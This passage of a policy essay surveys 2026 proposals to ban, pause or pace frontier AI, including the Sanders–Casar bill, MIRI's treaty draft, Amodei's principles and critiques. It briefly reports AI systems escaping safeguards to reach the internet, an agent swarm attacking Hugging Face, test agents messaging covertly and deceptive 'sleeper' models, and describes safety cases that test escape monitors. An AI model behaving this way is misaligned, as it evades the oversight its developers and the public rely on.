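Each pledge leaves it to the company to decide when the condition applies. OpenAI had just invoked its critical threshold for a new model, Astra, and according to Mowshowitz it locked the model down and took some extra precautions. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill. OpenAI could claim to have kept its promise, but Sanders's Senate office maintained in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to back up its words. There was no outside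 judge to settle the matter, and a company can also rewrite its pledge. Casar argues that no other industry gets to operate by its own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### Defining the banned systems

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill that could send people to prison, so it needs to define what it bans more exactly than an open letter does. It gives two definitions, and a system that meets either one would be illegal.

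Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This would have outlawed AGI and perhaps some chatbots, since a model that translates, writes code and drafts contracts already matches many people across a fairly broad range of tasks. By 23 September, when the sponsors introduced the bill, the definition covered only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

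The new wording is narrower but still covers much more than superintelligence in the usual sense. An AI that beat the average office worker at most tasks might be years away from outperforming the best scientists. The sponsors' summaries do not specify which humans they mean, though a company would mainly need to know this to decide whether it may start a training run.

The second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government. This is much closer to what the sponsors fear. But nobody can test for that ability directly, so inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

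The bill would also ban systems with some of those lesser abilities, which it terms "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement in particular, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Accounts differ on how strictly the bill treats self-modification. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it only as a warning sign.

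Precursors are easier to test for than the power to overthrow a government, but banning them may cover too much. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and so did the model in Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment. Regulators who interpret deception literally might have to outlaw models that millions of people use, but if they interpret it loosely, companies will argue over every case. Legislators often write a broad prohibition and leave an agency to draw the exact line, as they do with dangerous drugs. This bill seems to take the same approach, so how well it works would depend on the agency.

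### The pause in the bill

The agency would be a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill would pause work on advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold for the pause as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in total to train a model. The department's secretary would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above the threshold, or deploy one that was not already public. Taken literally, this would also stop a company from retraining a released model to correct dangerous behaviour.

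The length of the pause would depend largely on the president, who would nominate the secretary. The president could shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and having it issue weak rules, or extend it by leaving posts empty.

Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, made an objection to Amodei's proposals that also applies to the bill. According to Common Dreams, they argue that case-by-case approval is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, and that companies would go on taking the same risks with official approval. The ban on superintelligence is meant to stop dangerous systems that the approval process misses, but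 it also requires someone to recognise them in time.

The department could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its intellectual property and face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as forced dissolution. People who recklessly violated certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Owning or funding a banned system would also be illegal, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

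Some people who worry about superintelligence find the bill to ban it excessive. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that the country needed "a more measured approach". Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, endorsed it because he thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

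The bill was still in committee in November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Counting chips

A national ban cannot stop companies in other countries from continuing development. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it, using computing power as a proxy for danger, which cannot be measured directly.

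The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. It allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models but could not train another at GPT-4's scale.

To make this enforceable, the draft would require owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to move their AI chips into monitored facilities. That many H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so the rule would cover university departments and small firms as well as large companies. The draft would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without such a ban, someone could find a method that needs far fewer chips and train a dangerous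 model below the threshold.

Critics of a halt say that enforcing it would take an intolerable amount of surveillance. This seems overstated for the chips. Only a few factories can make them, large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much power as a town, and international inspections of nuclear plants are already widely accepted. The objection seems stronger against the research ban, because governments would have to watch what scientists study and publish, including ideas that can be worked out on a whiteboard. MIRI's researchers would presumably answer that extinction would be worse, but someone who puts the risk at 1% rather than 90% may not think the surveillance is justified.

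They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty. They also warn that it might not be enough if AI advances or methods change before governments adopt it.

### Stopping alone

Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His complaint about voluntary commitments doesn't address that objection, since a mandatory pause could work better than voluntary commitments and still bind only one side. The bill would require the government to seek agreements abroad and to use export controls, which would slow rivals that depend on American technology. But the domestic pause would begin immediately, whether or not other countries joined.

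The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has a better reply, which is that companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, as they often say they are. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by carrying on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone stopped. Irving argues that if continuing is dangerous enough, a company that carries on endangers itself too, and one that stops makes it easier for the next to stop. He adds that this depends on how bad the danger is and is not true of every race. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, was not yet persuaded in August, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

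Irving's argument works better for companies than for countries. An American laboratory that stops has a good chance of influencing colleagues at nearby laboratories, who read the same research and may have signed the same letters, but it has less influence over a government that suspects a trick. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, would therefore have the United States stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international, according to Common Dreams. This gives up some bargaining power, because China would be negotiating with a country that had already stopped, but it would be hard to accuse the United States of using the talks to get further ahead.

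### The data-centre moratorium

People often confuse the ban with another Sanders bill, which he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026. It would place a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. Its supporters hoped to allow time for federal rules, according to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. It restricts construction but not training.

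Loss of control is only one of the problems the bill addresses. The moratorium would end once Congress had passed laws providing for federal review of AI products before release, protection against job losses, and a share of the industry's wealth for the public. New data centres would also have to create union jobs, get no subsidies, and avoid raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and nearby communities could reject them. These conditions address the grievances behind many local votes on data centres. Preventing a rogue superintelligence would not require union jobs, and a worker worried about electricity prices might support the moratorium without thinking about superintelligence.

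One weakness of the moratorium as a way to slow AI is that companies could relocate. A company that cannot build a data centre in Virginia could build one in the Gulf. Sanders anticipated this, and the bill would forbid the export of chips for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so the result would be close to an embargo. That would hold back new data centres abroad that rely on American chips, but not the ones already running. It would also give other countries a strong reason to make their own chips.

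The second weakness of a moratorium on growth in computing power is that algorithms would continue to become more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power, or a considerably better one with the machines it already had. But the estimate comes from years when companies could run ever larger experiments, so progress in algorithms would probably slow somewhat if their computing power stopped growing.

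### When a halt ends

A halt on training alone would let companies keep buying chips to serve their customers. When the halt ended, they would have far more computing power than when it began, and might use it all at once. Researchers call this stored-up capacity a compute overhang.

Suppose a halt lasts three years and the stock of chips doubles every year, an invented figure. Companies then end up with 8 times as much hardware. If algorithms also keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the algorithms become about 23 times as efficient. The first training run after the halt could then be equivalent to one about 180 times as large as the last run before it. Without the halt, the same growth would have come in several steps, with a model to study at each one. People who, like Amodei, expect to learn how to control AI from successive models would lose those intermediate models.

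The simplest way to keep unused computing capacity from building up during a halt is to limit chips as well, as MIRI's draft tries to do. Governments could also raise the legal threshold gradually, perhaps threefold a year, so that the stored capacity came into use in steps. Three years of safety research would also have accumulated, so a sudden jump in 2030 might still be safer than a gradual climb that reached the same level in 2028. That depends on whether safety researchers can make much progress without new models to study.

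In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If a pause comes too early, researchers spend it studying models that have little in common with the dangerous ones, and the public may not accept a second one when it is needed. If only the most careful companies pause, the others take the lead.

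A halt may also never end, depending on how the proposal is written. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ends without another vote, once the department is ready. The data-centre moratorium ends only when Congress passes a law that expressly lifts it, and since most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, 41 senators could keep it in place indefinitely. Under the Statement's conditions, a lasting split among scientists would keep superintelligence illegal.

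Some supporters don't object to a halt that never ends. Sanders and Casar mean their ban on superintelligence to be permanent, and anyone who thinks its risks will always be unacceptable should want that. For supporters who see a halt as a way to buy time, an endless one would mean giving up cures and wealth that a safe superintelligence might have provided. They can reply that most of the pressure would be to end the halt early, since some of the richest companies in the world would lobby every year to start again. A halt that ended before anyone had solved the control problem seems at least as likely as one that lasted longer than needed.

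## Proposals to slow down without stopping

Pacing avoids the problem of how to end a halt, because development never stops. Companies would keep training stronger models but take longer over each one. Daniel Eth, an AI safety commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to braking a car. He compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least until someone can turn the engine off. This leaves open how much slower companies should go and how outsiders could tell whether they had slowed down.

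### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of frontier developers, starts from their companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but capabilities might outgrow people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then want more time. Yet each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier development at once. The signatories' request to the US government is meant to address this lack of tools.

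The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits much of the letter's success to this. People could sign it even if they thought it was too early to act, and without endorsing any particular view of how bad things might get. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Amodei. Altman did not, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). That article, from the agency AFP, wrongly describes the letter as a call to slow the release of advanced models.

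The letter's wording is broad enough for people with different views to support, so their support reveals little about which rule any of them would accept. Leo Gao of OpenAI says people must coordinate to slow down a "deadly race" if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

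### Why now and not in 2023

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the time to slow down had come. One of his reasons was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He cited work by Anthropic and "An Alien Mind", an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

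He does not think the same argument worked in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models provide a great deal of evidence about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and they used it to work on alignment, he thinks they could greatly reduce the risk.

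This argument seems right about alignment research, but it somewhat underrates what a pause in 2023 could have achieved. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, published in January 2024, taught researchers something about deception using the models they had. Legislators could also have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, neither of which requires an advanced model. And the argument could justify putting off a pause forever, since next year's models will always be better to study than this year's. Amodei would presumably answer that once a model can show researchers serious misbehaviour, it is already close to being able to do serious harm.

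In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the letter, lists what he would do with the time. He would improve the tools for seeing what happens inside a model, build a profession of independent auditors and give it plenty of practice, automate alignment research, and have outsiders investigate individual cases of misbehaviour. He would also prepare society for biological attacks. Some of this work could put money and staff to use immediately, but auditors would need years to become good at a job that hardly exists yet.

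Amodei adds that society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI. That is a reason to slow down even if researchers solve alignment quickly, but there is no obvious way to tell when society has deliberated long enough.

### Evaluators, thresholds and safety cases

Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He expects some steps to be much harder than others and does not insist on taking them in order.

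An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has roughly the same access as an employee. Without one, a developer usually decides which finished model outsiders may test and for how long. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the company trains its models, check whether staff follow the company's published safety rules, and report incidents. Any agreement to slow down depends on this kind of access. If a company promised not to use its newest model for AI research for two weeks, nobody outside could check whether it kept the promise without such access. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

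Evaluators also need capability thresholds to check models against. To set one, a developer or regulator chooses a level of ability in advance and specifies the safeguards a model must have once it reaches that level. The developer tests each model during and after training. If a model crosses the threshold without the required safeguards, the developer stops work on it until they are in place.

A safety case is one way to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where an operator has to argue in writing that a plant is safe to run. An AI developer might claim that it can use a new model for research without the model escaping. It would break this claim into parts and give evidence for each, for example that the model cannot break out of its locked test environment, or that a monitoring system will catch it in time if it tries. To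 test the monitoring, staff could instruct the model to try to escape and count how often the system detects the attempts. Reviewers would then look for gaps in the argument, such as the possibility that the model was not really trying. If they accept the case, the developer may proceed only with that model in that setting.

A safety case can cover only what its authors know about. OpenAI might have written a convincing one for its test agents in July 2026, since it did not know that they could exchange messages.

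OpenAI's statement of 30 November combines the two procedures, since developers would have to demonstrate their safeguards at each threshold. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the models do, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

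(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the words of a two-word text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The measure is useful because it is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki, who had presented the idea on 22 November, admits it is hard to compare between companies. It also misses gains from techniques such as having a model reason step by step, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them with internal code. OpenAI therefore proposes using perplexity alongside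 other evaluations, though it has not said where the first threshold should be.

Mowshowitz likes the idea of requiring safety cases but admits they are harder to implement than other ways of pacing. The AI Futures Project thinks safety cases are the wrong method for now and would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A cap is much easier to check, but it slows harmless research as well as dangerous research.

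### Law, agreement or a consortium

By the end of November, Amodei wanted a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI describe the five principles of his second essay, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They publicly disclose serious incidents.
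2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. The authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. All frontier companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
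5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds, and the authorities can block models that reach them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first two principles extend oversight to what happens before release. The fifth could slow development the most, but it is also the vaguest, since Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. Depending on how strict the agency is, the fifth principle could nearly halt frontier development or might never block anything.

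A government power to block models would have some precedent. Earlier in 2026, according to ARY News, the US government invoked national security to hold back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied voluntarily until it reversed the orders. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports giving the government this power. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he expects contested judgment calls under any process because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather have the government make them than companies that profit from going ahead.

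OpenAI's proposal relies on standards shared by companies and includes no specific role for governments. OpenAI does not specify who would check that companies respect the limits or what would happen if one ignored them. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refused to comply could endanger the public.

The economist Samuel Hammond's proposal lies between the two. He wants companies to form a consortium under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets competitors cooperate under government supervision and gives them some protection from antitrust suits. They would need this because competitors who agree to delay their products normally look like a cartel. Amodei had also warned in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

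In the proposal Mowshowitz quotes, members of a consortium would share safety and security practices and fund an independent organisation to test models. The consortium would also collect incident reports, monitor how members use models internally, set standards, and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

Hammond's reason is that slow human work used to create gaps between models, which gave people time to test the last one and adapt to it. Automated research would remove those gaps, and the consortium would deliberately restore them. Once AI does all the research, he expects at least one jump every 24 hours like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, which took months. He notes that a simple extrapolation of release dates gives a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubts that daily releases would make sense.

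A consortium could start work sooner than Congress could pass Amodei's five principles. But it would let the companies that most need restraining set their own limits, and it might not bind a company that refused to join. Altman, who is open to pacing, has said that pacing must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion among the leading companies. A private agreement to delay new models would be hard to distinguish from collusion, which is a reason for the government to supervise it.

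### Promises and delays

While these proposals were under discussion, both companies voluntarily slowed some of their work. OpenAI did so mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused its own testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. At the end of that month OpenAI also stopped the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage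 and that it did not know whether other companies were observing similar standards.

Anthropic postponed pretraining for six weeks, though Amodei stresses that no incident prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that the delay was useful and perhaps overdue. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

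Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, though it released two models in November.

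These delays differ from companies' earlier promises. The pledges that Sanders quoted in August had the form "if a model becomes this dangerous, then we will stop", which policy writers call if-then commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared such commitments to an early version of a product. Rigorous research on AI risks could take decades, so he wanted companies to publish rough rules quickly, try them out, and revise them. He suggested that critics worry less about the rules' lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions.

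In February 2026 Anthropic revised its rules so that it no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Karnofsky had argued for revising commitments as companies came to understand the risks better, but a competitor's position doesn't show how dangerous Anthropic's own models are. The change is easy to defend on other grounds, since a careful company that stops while a careless one continues may not make anyone safer. But a promise that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead is worth little when the leading companies are, as Amodei himself says, rarely more than a few months apart.

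Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway, by an amount it chose itself. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. So the public now has a small delay, which Anthropic can end, in place of the large promise about the future that it withdrew.

### How much a waiting period slows development

The waiting period is the easiest of these measures to quantify. As an illustration, suppose a company takes T days to get from one generation of models to the next, and cannot start on the next generation until it is allowed to use the latest model. A wait of w days then lengthens the cycle from T to T + w days, a factor of (T + w)/T.

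| Days per generation (T) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.16 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 7 | 10 |

When a generation takes 90 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds little delay. If automated research cut a generation to 10 days, the same wait would more than double the cycle, and a 90-day wait would make it ten times as long. A fixed wait therefore has a greater proportional effect as progress speeds up. Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from getting out of control.

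These factors are upper limits, because work would not stop during the wait. Researchers could continue with the previous model, prepare data and experiments to run with the new model as soon as the wait ended, and work on several generations at once. With a 60-day wait and a new model every 10 days, they would be using a model about six generations old. They would still make progress, but how much more slowly would depend on how much better the newer models were.

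In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers can keep using the best model already allowed, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

Lifland estimates the delay to earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively. These estimates agree fairly well with Gould and Bostock's results but don't independently confirm them, since both come from the same group's modelling. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. He also makes the generous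 assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposed law covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

Postponing pretraining delays dangerous capabilities even less. Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week delay will put them off by 2 or 3 days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continued. Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Both can be right, because a company can lose a good part of its lead over competitors through a delay that barely affects when dangerous AI arrives.

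None of these figures is close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. He could reply that an agency might lengthen the wait and that the fifth principle could stop a dangerous model altogether, but most of the extra time would then depend on thresholds that nobody has set.

### Too little

Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will take Anthropic to the point where it can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. The waits would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers this generous to Amodei, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days suggests he is right.

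Amodei calls the wait a small first step and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt even his own 60 days unless competitors are guaranteed to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Campaigners call the most drastic version of this approach SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". People who worry about AI disagree about it. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have criticised his arguments.

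Anthropic's case for not stopping alone depends on what Amodei calls the Race to the Top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei admits a tension in this approach, because a company influences others most when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

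Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic also makes others race to superintelligence, and the standard it wants them to match is still woefully inadequate. He notes that, by Amodei's account, the Race to the Top also works from second place, though less well. So Anthropic could slow down considerably and keep some of its influence. It is hard to tell how much, since the evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own experience.

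Lifland disagrees more fundamentally, because he thinks it will take many years of slowdown, not one or two, to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, resuming development only if the talks failed. By Amodei's own estimate, US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a US-only slowdown of a year or two would use up the entire lead unless something also slowed China. He hopes export controls on chips will do that.

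### Self-appointed regulators

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, objects to who is making the proposal. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his conscience, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient.

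Karpf's best argument is that the evaluators would not be independent of Anthropic. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. If they earn the same, he expects the money to come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. He compares the result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

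Karpf wrote this in September, and the November essay answers part of it. Under the third principle, the law would require companies to admit evaluators, so Anthropic could no longer send them away. Karpf also overstates his case when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing and an agency that could block models. The problem of pay remains. Governments could finance the evaluators through a levy on the companies, so that no company chose or paid its own, but few governments could match the salaries.

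Karpf would rather begin with existing law. He agrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could hold AI companies liable for harm much more aggressively. This would not require anyone to trust Amodei. But liability mostly applies after harm is done, which helps little if the harm is permanent.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation in its favour. Leading companies can benefit even from strict rules, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that smaller rivals cannot. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for accelerationists and judged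 that Clark and Amodei were sincere. A rule can still shut out competitors even if the people proposing it are sincere.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, repeated the charge on the day Amodei's second essay came out, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that if rules apply only to companies that can afford large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and keep newcomers out. He added that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could shut it down.

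The details of Anthropic's proposals count against the first part of this claim. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework the company published in June. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be far below these thresholds. A company that spends a billion dollars on research can afford an independent evaluator and a risk report every six months.

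The waiting period would probably hurt the leader most. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company catching up could use its new model immediately. Amodei also opposes a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company looking for protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite.

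Pacing could still favour whoever is ahead. The personal blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) observes that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, because the money would keep coming in while its competitors were paused. This advantage would be smaller under pacing than under a full pause, and smaller still if only the newest models had to wait. It would be larger under capability thresholds if a company that had already passed one could keep selling its model while companies that reached it later waited for approval.

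Anthropic's listing made these suspicions worse. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the listing. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most in any listing on record. Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days later, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early that day. Investors may have been reacting to his statement in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude was helping it to build faster. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after he wrote this.

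Being publicly listed also gives Anthropic a new reason to hurry. It now has outside shareholders who will notice if a six-week delay grows to six months, and no law yet requires its competitors to delay too.

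## The argument for going faster

Many critics of pacing say the proposed delays are too short, but accelerationists object to any delay. They expect AI to bring enormous benefits and think each month of waiting deprives people of them.

People who want to go faster give several different reasons. Some see growth as a natural tendency that people should assist. Others want to save lives through earlier cures, fear the power a government would need to slow AI, or believe that engineers can make a technology safe only once people use it. Someone can accept one of these reasons without the others, and they lead to different policies. For example, someone who mainly wants cures could accept a powerful regulator that approved medical AI quickly, which someone who fears powerful regulators would reject.

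### Growth as a natural tendency

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos announced it, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Journalists later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In July 2022, he and another pseudonymous author, bayeslord, set out the idea in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

Verdon and bayeslord start from work by the physicist Jeremy England. They write that matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy from its surroundings and disperses it. Life does this well because it makes copies of itself, and intelligence helps living things find more resources. Companies and states compete for resources on a larger scale, and markets direct resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation. Verdon and bayeslord therefore consider capitalism a form of intelligence.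 They want to help this process along, towards civilisations that capture ever more energy, and they call this following the "will of the universe".

Even if the physics is sound, it doesn't show that growth is good. In a comment under the essay, one reader imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body nourish younger organisms. Thermodynamics also describes which way a process tends to go, but not how fast, and the same fuel can drive an engine or blow it up. If the universe tends to produce larger civilisations anyway, it is unclear why anyone needs to speed up their growth.

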